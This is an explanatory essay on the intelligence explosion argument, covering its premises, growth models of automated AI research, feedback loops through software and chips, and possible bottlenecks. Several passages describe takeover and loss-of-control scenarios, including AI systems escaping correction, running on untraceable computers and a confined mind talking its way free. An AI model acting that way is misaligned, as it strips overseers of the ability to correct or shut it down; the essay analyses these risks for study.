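# Intelligence explosion, technology explosion and the concentration of power

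## The argument and its main terms

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Later writers extended the argument from AI to technology in general, then to factories and weapons, and finally to who would hold political power afterwards.

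Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. AI systems come to do AI research as well as human experts do.
2. Those systems build better systems, which build better ones again, and this feedback loop quickly carries AI far beyond the human experts.
3. Intelligence of that kind speeds up science and technology in general, well outside AI.
4. The new technology turns into physical and military capability, such as robots, factories, weapons and tools for breaking into computers.
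5. These gains go first to one actor (a company, a state, a small group), and that actor can keep its lead.
6. The AI systems may themselves become that actor, in place of the people who built them.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out an earlier, shorter version of the argument in numbered steps so that critics could see exactly what they would have to deny. Numbering the premises of the longer version helps for the same reason. For example, someone who thinks that slow laboratory experiments set the pace of science can accept premises 1 and 2 but reject premise 3. A critic who expects rivals to copy every advance within months can accept all the claims about technology and still reject the lasting lead in premise 5.

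A reader who gives each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, gives all six together a chance of about 26 per cent (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). But most of the worrying conclusions don't need all six, and some of the steps can be bypassed.

### Which conclusions need which premises

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to conclude that AI far beyond human level arrives soon after AI that matches human experts. The conclusion that technology in general speeds up also requires premise 3, but it may not require premise 2. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a scenario in which AI matches human researchers but no self-improving loop follows. More chips and ordinary gains in efficiency still multiply AI research effort about fivefold a year, and on their simple model that would bring more than three hundred years of technological progress,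 at today's pace, within a decade. The feedback loop is therefore only one way to get abundant AI researchers, though perhaps the fastest, and refuting it would not refute the case for a general speed-up of technology.

Power concentration means that one person, group, company, state or AI system can act without effective checks from others. For power to concentrate in human hands, premise 5 must hold, along with enough of premises 1 to 4 to give someone a useful lead. Premise 6 is not required, and the people holding power need something close to its opposite, AI systems that reliably follow instructions.

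Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems whose actions matter to them. It requires capable systems and a failure to keep them in check, which is the core of premise 6, but it doesn't require a single leader.

Each outcome can occur without the other. For example, a president could have an army and police made up of AI-run machines that obey every order. A human would still be in control, because the president could redirect or switch off any of the machines, but the citizens would control nothing. No court, parliament or mutinous general could stop the president. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that the machines' obedience matters so much because even dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon them.

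Suppose instead that dozens of companies and governments run AI systems that outthink their operators, and that these systems gradually stop responding to correction. Copies run on computers nobody can trace. The systems bargain and compete with one another, and none dominates. Power has not become concentrated, but humans can't regain control of the systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats the erosion of checks on power and the loss of human control as separate risks. Under the second, it describes a similar scenario, in which persistent networks of AI systems operate outside their operators' infrastructure and against human interests.

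The two outcomes can also occur together, when one AI system holds the unchecked power itself. Early writers tended to picture only this combined case. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes a timeline of early arguments that quotes Cade, who predicted in 1966 that a nation led by a superior machine would rise quickly to world domination. He also thought the nation would in effect have surrendered to the machine's judgment to get there. Separating the outcomes matters in practice because a remedy for one may worsen the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to have access to frontier AI to guard against concentration of power, but this also increases the number of systems that somebody has to keep in check.

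### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems working together, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A program that only beats every human at chess does not qualify. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

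Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a human-equivalent mind that only runs very fast "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that are better as well as faster. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. Chalmers likewise does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. The distinction matters less than it seems for an argument about power, because a large staff of merely competent strategists who finish a year's thinking in an afternoon would be hard to beat.

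The term "superintelligence" implies neither consciousness nor autonomy. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. An autonomous superintelligence chooses and carries out long courses of action without a human directing each step, whereas one that only answers questions leaves any action to the people who ask them. Premise 6, unlike premise 5, relies on autonomy. Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind in the question-answering role for long. He expected that a confined mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free.

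### The three explosions

Premise 2 depends on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Such a loop can produce gradual progress. Better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues note, and no explosion followed. They suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work of building the next generation it could take over from people.

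In the near term, people who make this argument worry most about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly only through better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Developers can use an improved program almost at once, without waiting years for new chip factories to be built.

In an explosion, the rate of improvement itself climbs steeply because of what AI contributes to it. A company can release a somewhat better model every month, and progress may still be steady. Chan and colleagues describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and they judge that the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion. They admit that nobody has yet devised a precise test for when the rate of improvement is climbing steeply enough to count as one.

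People also confuse an intelligence explosion with a mathematical singularity, a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. The confusion has a respectable source. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined human-level machines designing their own processors and doubling computing speed every two years of their own working time. After the first doubling the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

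2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and within those four years speed passes every finite level. Chalmers, who reports the argument, calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion: machines could get faster without getting cleverer, or the reverse. He adds that physical law rules out the infinity. Chan and colleagues say the same of the growth models in current use, since hardware can only operate so fast and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. None of this counts against an intelligence explosion as defined above. A process that speeds up tenfold and then levels off never reaches infinity, and it could still leave every human institution behind.

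Premise 3 concerns the technology explosion, a large acceleration of scientific and technological progress in general, caused by abundant AI research labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a century of progress in a decade as their benchmark. The technology explosion could lag well behind the intelligence explosion. For example, AI might become brilliant in a year while drug trials still take as long as they do now.

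The industrial explosion, part of premise 4, is accelerating growth in physical production as machines build more and better machines with little human labour. An ordinary boom, however large, doesn't qualify. Human labour is a bottleneck in today's factories. It limits the whole process because it cannot speed up with the other inputs, and adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this limit to disappear once AI and dexterous robots can replace almost all skilled labour, because the industrial base could then build copies of itself. The new factories would also make chips and power plants, which would contribute to the intelligence explosion.

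### Power, control and a hard case

In this argument, power is the ability to get one's way against opposition. Wealth helps, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count economic concentration among the routes to political domination. But a company's wealth alone does not amount to a concentration of power. A company may be worth more than many countries produce in a year and still lose a lawsuit, pay a fine or watch its engineers leave for a rival. Chan and colleagues argue that such checks, within and between states and companies, hold only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

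Control is the ability to correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A single program that doesn't follow instructions is a fault that people can fix. Loss of control begins when they no longer have any way to fix such faults.

A system can meet some of these definitions without meeting others. For example, one might surpass every human in mathematics and in cyber work (attacking and defending computer networks) but be unable to run a factory. If the only reason is that it has no hands, it may still be a superintelligence, since the definition covers intellectual work and a capable system can direct human workers. If it cannot plan production, judge suppliers or manage people, it cannot do "nearly all intellectual work" and is a very strong specialist.

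The specialist system could still matter a lot. Mathematics and programming make up much of AI research, so premises 1 and 2 might hold. Premise 3 would hold only in some fields, mostly those that advance through reasoning and simulation. There would be no industrial explosion. But Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as a place where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which would make premise 5 relevant even without new factories. They also see reason for hope, because systems that became superhuman in narrow fields long before they did so in general would give society more time to respond. Both points seem to me true of the same system, so a single threshold called "superintelligence" is a poor warning sign.

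### From a radio talk to a policy warning

The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from the early years of the electronic computer. In the late 1940s John von Neumann argued that above a certain level of complexity, automata could build others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) thought that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" once they had started to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

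Good (1965) supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. His best-known sentence calls it the last invention that man need ever make. Many quotations end there, including the one in Chalmers's paper, but the fuller text that Vinge reproduces adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The problem of control was therefore part of the argument from the start. The condition is odd, though, because it relies on the machine to tell us how to restrain it, and a machine that was not already docile would have no reason to do so.

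Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky later dropped his 1996 argument from hardware trends and turned to the danger. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described Good's intelligence explosion as a possible source of catastrophe and said their institute's aim was to reduce that risk.

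Chalmers brought the subject into academic philosophy. He argued that superintelligence would probably follow within centuries unless a "defeater" intervened, meaning a disaster, a lack of will or active prevention. A symposium on his paper drew 26 contributions, to which Chalmers (2012) replied. The core argument stops at the existence of superintelligence, roughly where premise 2 ends. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) said far more about what a leading project could do with its advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse then distinguished the intelligence, technology and industrial explosions, and treated takeover by humans as a danger in its own right, alongside takeover by AI. They were arguing against the view that everything depends on whether AI systems share human goals.

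On 28 September 2026, a paper by Chan and colleagues brought the argument to policymakers. Its 22 authors include people who build the technology, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, with extreme risks to human control and to checks on power. They ask governments to gain visibility into that research, develop ways to constrain it and prepare for its effects before it outpaces them. They also call such an explosion far from certain, as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

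## How AI that improves AI could cause an intelligence explosion

AI research is mostly intellectual work that people do on computers. A researcher thinks of a change to the way a system learns, writes the code, runs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. An AI system that can do these jobs adds labour to the research effort. The extra labour leads to better software, which makes the next AI system more capable, able to run on less computing power, or both. The company developing it can then run more and better AI researchers on the same chips and set them to work on the next improvement.

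The feedback loop is weak while people still do most of the research. If AI handles a tenth of the tasks, a better AI speeds up only that tenth. Chan and colleagues point out that as AI takes over more of the research, each software advance speeds up a larger share of it. When AI does all of the research, each advance speeds up all of it, and most of the mathematical models start from full automation.

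### How many AI researchers could run on today's chips

The automated workforce could be very large from the first day. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. To turn tokens into researchers, they look at a benchmark that gives AI systems research tasks, on which models wrote about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They count that as one researcher's working day. The sum is then

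10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers,

or 20 million. The number of tokens in a day's work could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so they give a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

This estimate assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, although the company would keep some of it for paying customers. Both assumptions could be wrong, but even the low end of the range is hundreds of times the size of the present workforce.

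To gauge what so many researchers would achieve, Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case, in which today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. Progress would probably slow dramatically. The comparison is only a rough guide, because each additional researcher usually matters less as the team grows.

The AI workforce would also grow without anyone buying more chips. At full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply it a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The range is wide because the evidence on efficiency gains varies widely. The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall.

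### The growth model

A growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones take more work. To weigh the two effects against each other, Chan and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of improvement; if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

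The roles of the two exponents are easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

More labour raises the growth rate, and progress already made lowers it. With a fixed human staff, labour (E) stays the same while accumulated progress (A) rises, so growth slows. To keep software improving at a steady percentage rate, a company has to keep hiring.

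Full automation changes this because the labour now comes from the software itself. If a new version needs half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ,

and the growth rate becomes c · A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves.

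The balance is usually summarized by the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, so each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last and progress gradually fades. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

More simply, r is also the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). Cumulative input is all the effort so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100. Suppose that doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes the software double 1.4 times (r = 1.4). The better software then supplies more than twice as much labour, so the next doubling of cumulative effort takes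 less time than the last. This can't continue for ever, because r has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI, which are based on historical data. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The uncertainty is large, though, and in two of the three areas the range for r includes values below 1.

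The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements have recently taken to halve the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. The next ones take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and so on.

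For progress to become ten times faster, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Progress reaches ten times today's pace only at the end of the 17 months, and the average pace is much lower. Nine doublings at today's pace would take about 40 months, so the feedback loop saves roughly two years. Most of the acceleration comes late. The first four doublings take about a year, and the other five take less than five months. An outside observer might see little sign of an explosion until it was well advanced.

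The example is cautious in starting at today's pace and leaving out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers start work. Its λ of 1.40 is less cautious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another more than they got in one another's way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the standard economic form of the model, in which λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and β at 1.01, r would fall just below 1 and progress would not accelerate. This doesn't refute the example, because fitting the same historical data with a lower λ might also lower β, but the result depends heavily on these two uncertain numbers.

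### More labour or more intelligence?

Software can improve by doing the same work with less computing power or by doing work that no earlier system could do. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a single number, such as A, should weigh these kinds of improvement against each other.

If A measures the efficiency of running a system, E follows from A almost by definition, because doubling A means twice as many researchers, each as good as before. If A measures the efficiency of training, the same chips can train a more capable system, and calculating E requires deciding how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable. Their worked example depends on this assumption, because the 4.5 months and the estimates of λ and β all come from training efficiency.

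Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, concludes that models of this type describe what he suggests calling a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the fastest route would presumably combine both. Chan and colleagues note that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability would add more to research than the model allows.

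But efficiency might also rise enormously while some abilities lag behind. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. On tasks without such a check, performance may level off however much computing power is available. Even if A went to infinity, the system could then still fall short of people at some kinds of intellectual work.

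This leaves a gap in premise 2 of the argument, because abundant labour may not amount to superintelligence. A group of AI systems can count as a superintelligence, so numbers and speed alone might close the gap. That would work best for problems that can be solved by more people trying more things. Where even the best human researchers are stuck, twenty million more of the same quality might also get stuck.

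### Why faster growth need not reach infinity

In the worked example, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If this continued forever, all the doublings together would take about 19 months, and A would then be infinite. The model therefore breaks down about two months after the tenfold mark at 17 months. Physical limits rule out an infinite result, but real growth might follow the model's curve until it was close to some limit, or it might leave the curve much earlier.

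Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β in the equation for dA/dt rather than the ratio λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. In the worked example both are about 1.39, but only because β is almost exactly 1. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.25, the ratio would be 1.2 and the exponent 1.05.

When dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, any exponent above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. It is tempting to conclude that anything faster than exponential growth must do so. Ord gives a counterexample:

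dA/dt = A · log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value, and it is finite at every time t. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, about 24 million after two, and more than 10²⁰ after three.

Adding up the time needed for each small gain distinguishes the two kinds of growth. If dA/dt = f(A), a gain of dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). This integral is finite for f(A) = A^1.39 but infinite for f(A) = A · log A, because in the second case it grows like log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but without limit.

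This form of growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution increased with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another. Ord admits that this case is narrow and that a little duplicated effort could easily prevent such growth. His second, more important point is that the equations so far treat growth as smooth, with every small improvement feeding back into research as soon as it is found, whereas real feedback takes time.

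He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to get back to the microphone. Those steps are short enough that a smooth equation works well enough, but in AI a step can take months.

If every trip around the loop takes at least a week, there are at most 52 trips in a year. Even if each one multiplies A by a million, A will still be finite at the end of the year. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero, and do so quickly enough. Trips of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on would all fit into two years, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about processor speeds, but the total length of trips of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on would grow without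 limit, so A would never become infinite.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs in this stepwise model if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to more than any finite amount. The gains can meet this condition even if they get smaller from one generation to the next, provided they don't shrink too fast. But if the generation time stays above some minimum, there is no singularity, however large the gains are.

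Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. A loop that quadruples A on each two-month trip has the same doubling time as one that doubles A on each one-month trip, but twice the generation time. If each trip brings a bigger improvement than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same.

In the worked example, the ninth doubling takes about half a month, but Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can now take three months or more. If training runs stayed that long, several of the late doublings would have to arrive together in one new system, and the improved researchers could not start work until the run had finished. A loop in which an AI system rewrites the tools and instructions around a model can take only seconds, but Ord expects it to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

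His own picture of an explosion has four phases. In phase 0, humans do the research and progress is exponential at a human pace. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. In phase 2, the generation time is at its minimum and growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. In phase 3, the software runs out of room to improve and progress levels off. The picture assumes that each trip improves A by the same percentage. Other assumptions would change the shape of the curve.

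This means early measurements could mislead people. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in three successive months, the power-law model would suggest a coming singularity. But if the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and would always remain finite. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

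He does not find any of this reassuring. Even if AI made research ten times faster with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### How large and how fast

How much progress an explosion might bring depends on the initial jump in speed and the eventual limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate both in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their simulation starts when a company has AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the number of chips stays fixed.

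The company now has 900 times as much thinking going into research, but progress speeds up far less because the extra copies duplicate one another's work and everyone shares the same chips for experiments. In the paper's simple formula, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. After comparing this result with surveys of AI researchers and other methods, the paper uses a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8.

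What happens next depends on the returns to research effort. Davidson and Houlden define r as λα/β, where the additional factor α is the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than from computing power for experiments. They use a median of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reached that median through several debatable corrections, which took it from 1.4 up to about 4 and back down to 1.2.

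The limit is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first such system takes 10²⁸ calculations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ in thirty years of learning. That suggests AI could improve ten-thousandfold before it learns as efficiently as people do. They also list ways to do better than the brain, such as cleaner data and learning methods that biology could not use, and estimate a total improvement of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches this limit and reaches zero there.

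They ran the simulation many times with randomly chosen values and found these chances:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth here means all the progress AI has recently made in a year. The paper assumes that half of it came from more computing power, so three years' worth from software alone requires six years of software progress at the recent pace. It warns readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. According to the paper, progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and perhaps ten times, but thirty times would take a major new paradigm.

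With the median values in their formula, almost all of the gain in speed comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop mostly sustains it. They assume that software has recently doubled in quality every three months. The initial jump cuts this to about 11 days. The doubling time never falls below about ten days, and r drops below 1 after about seven more doublings. By the end of the year, software has doubled around 26 times, compared with four times in a normal year, which amounts to a little over three years of overall progress.

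The example from Chan and colleagues, by contrast, has no initial jump but a strong loop. The value of r determines only whether progress accelerates, and the difference between the exponents determines how sharply, so the two models behave differently even though their values of r, 1.39 and 1.2, look similar. The difference between the exponents is 0.39 in Chan and colleagues' example, where each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and 0.05 in the other model, where each takes 97 per cent as long. An objection to one model may therefore not apply to the other. Showing that r is slightly below 1 would refute Chan and colleagues' example, but with an eightfold jump at the start, several years of progress could still fit into one.

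Davidson and Houlden also tested two changes to their model. In the first, each new system took time to retrain, and some of the software gains went to shortening that training. This made almost no difference. In the second, AI sped up research gradually before full automation, which raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from about 17 to 32 per cent. They attribute the increase to the higher returns and more distant limits they assumed in that version.

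The weakest part of the simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* is probably its range for the distance to the limit. In the comments on the forum version, a co-author agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

AI took about three years to progress from GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, to ChatGPT, and about three more to reach o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. The number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year. In an illustration from 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, three years of such gains in one year would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million, and the later ones would also be smarter.

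### Slower loops through chips and factories

If the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion, AI could still speed up its own progress by improving chips and producing more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI improves things such as algorithms and data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as the chip designer Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

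| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5, using energy captured on Earth |

The paper describes these numbers as very rough, and its own summary gives 13 orders of magnitude for software. The percentages also leave out anything people might do to slow the process, such as regulation.

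The delays differ because each successive loop depends more on physical production. Training a leading model takes about three months, and improving a finished model takes much less time. A better chip design is no use until factories have made enough of the new chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate this delay from Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every twelve months. At that rate, making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. Expanding chip production first requires building new factories.

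They expect AI to take over the work in the same order. AI companies have all the data on their own research and can test a new algorithm on a computer. Chip designers rely more on knowledge that experts pass on in person and have to check their ideas with physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate once they are running. Over the past decades, each doubling of total hardware research effort produced about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. Davidson and colleagues estimate r at about 4 for chip technology, after adjusting for the share of human labour, the benefits of smarter systems and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. They would lower this further, without specifying by how much, because experts think today's chip technology is nearing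 fundamental limits, but they still expect r to be comfortably above 1. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is already about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials lower r, but in the past innovation has more than made up for that.

When several loops run at once, their values of r add up. A software loop with an r of 0.7 would fade on its own, but it could still contribute to an explosion together with a chip loop at 0.5. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90 per cent for all three loops. Each added loop raises the chance less than it would if the loops were independent, because all of them will be weak if extra intelligence turns out to be of little help in research.

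Acceleration therefore becomes more likely as more loops join in, but it starts more slowly. Davidson and colleagues think an explosion lasting minutes, hours or days, which Nick Bostrom had considered possible in 2014, is now very unlikely, because chips are limited and training takes months. They find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips, so the other loops start quickly. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until AI has improved the supply of chips. In the gradual one, neither software nor chip technology is enough for acceleration, and the full set of loops starts at roughly the pace of the early 2020s before becoming extremely fast.

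In the last two scenarios, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large expansion of industry, and more companies and countries are involved. According to Davidson and colleagues, strategists have given these scenarios relatively little thought.

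## What could stop the feedback loop, and what the evidence shows so far

An intelligence explosion requires the feedback loop to speed up AI research more than other factors slow it down. Chan and colleagues list diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that inherently take time. Any of these could delay an explosion or lower its peak, but only some could prevent one. Most of the evidence on the factors that could prevent one comes from a few small studies.

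### Diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues took the estimates of r, the returns to research effort, in their worked example from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, Ho and Whitfill compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold of 1 at which progress accelerates after full automation.

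The 90 per cent intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1.

Counting papers also misses ideas that cross from one field to another. Language models use "residual connections", for example, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. If software improves at a steady rate, r is the growth of research output divided by the growth of research inputs. Expressed as continuous annual rates, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 (a threefold gain each year), spending on computing power by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, their guess at its share of research spending. With these numbers,

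r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96,

which is slightly too low for acceleration. But OpenAI also draws on academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the growth of inputs and raise r.

A deeper problem with both methods is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when they use little. An estimate that credits all of this to new ideas overstates what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues accept that this biases r upwards, but they also name omissions that bias it downwards, such as improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

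The growth equation may not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that if researchers are added fast enough, the equation predicts almost unlimited progress within minutes, although even the best researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* takes up this objection. In an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, the effect of new researchers depends on how good the software already is, so suddenly adding many of them cannot produce a sudden leap in progress, which is a reason to expect a slower explosion.

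An r below 1 would weaken the feedback loop more, because software alone could not keep progress accelerating, though the initial jump in speed might still be large.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test new methods by running them on chips, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips stays roughly fixed. Whether this stops the loop depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated from the choices of AI companies. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants to keep its costs down uses more computing power per researcher:

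ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K is the computing power used for research, H the number of human researchers, w the wage and p the price of computing power. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0, the ratio K/H does not change, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power and has no use for more. If σ is 2.58, the company uses about 380 times as much computing power per researcher (10^2.58).

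When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is the usual one, that r exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about one-third, which lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. (Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a similar correction, along with others that raise r.) When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and an explosion occurs only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

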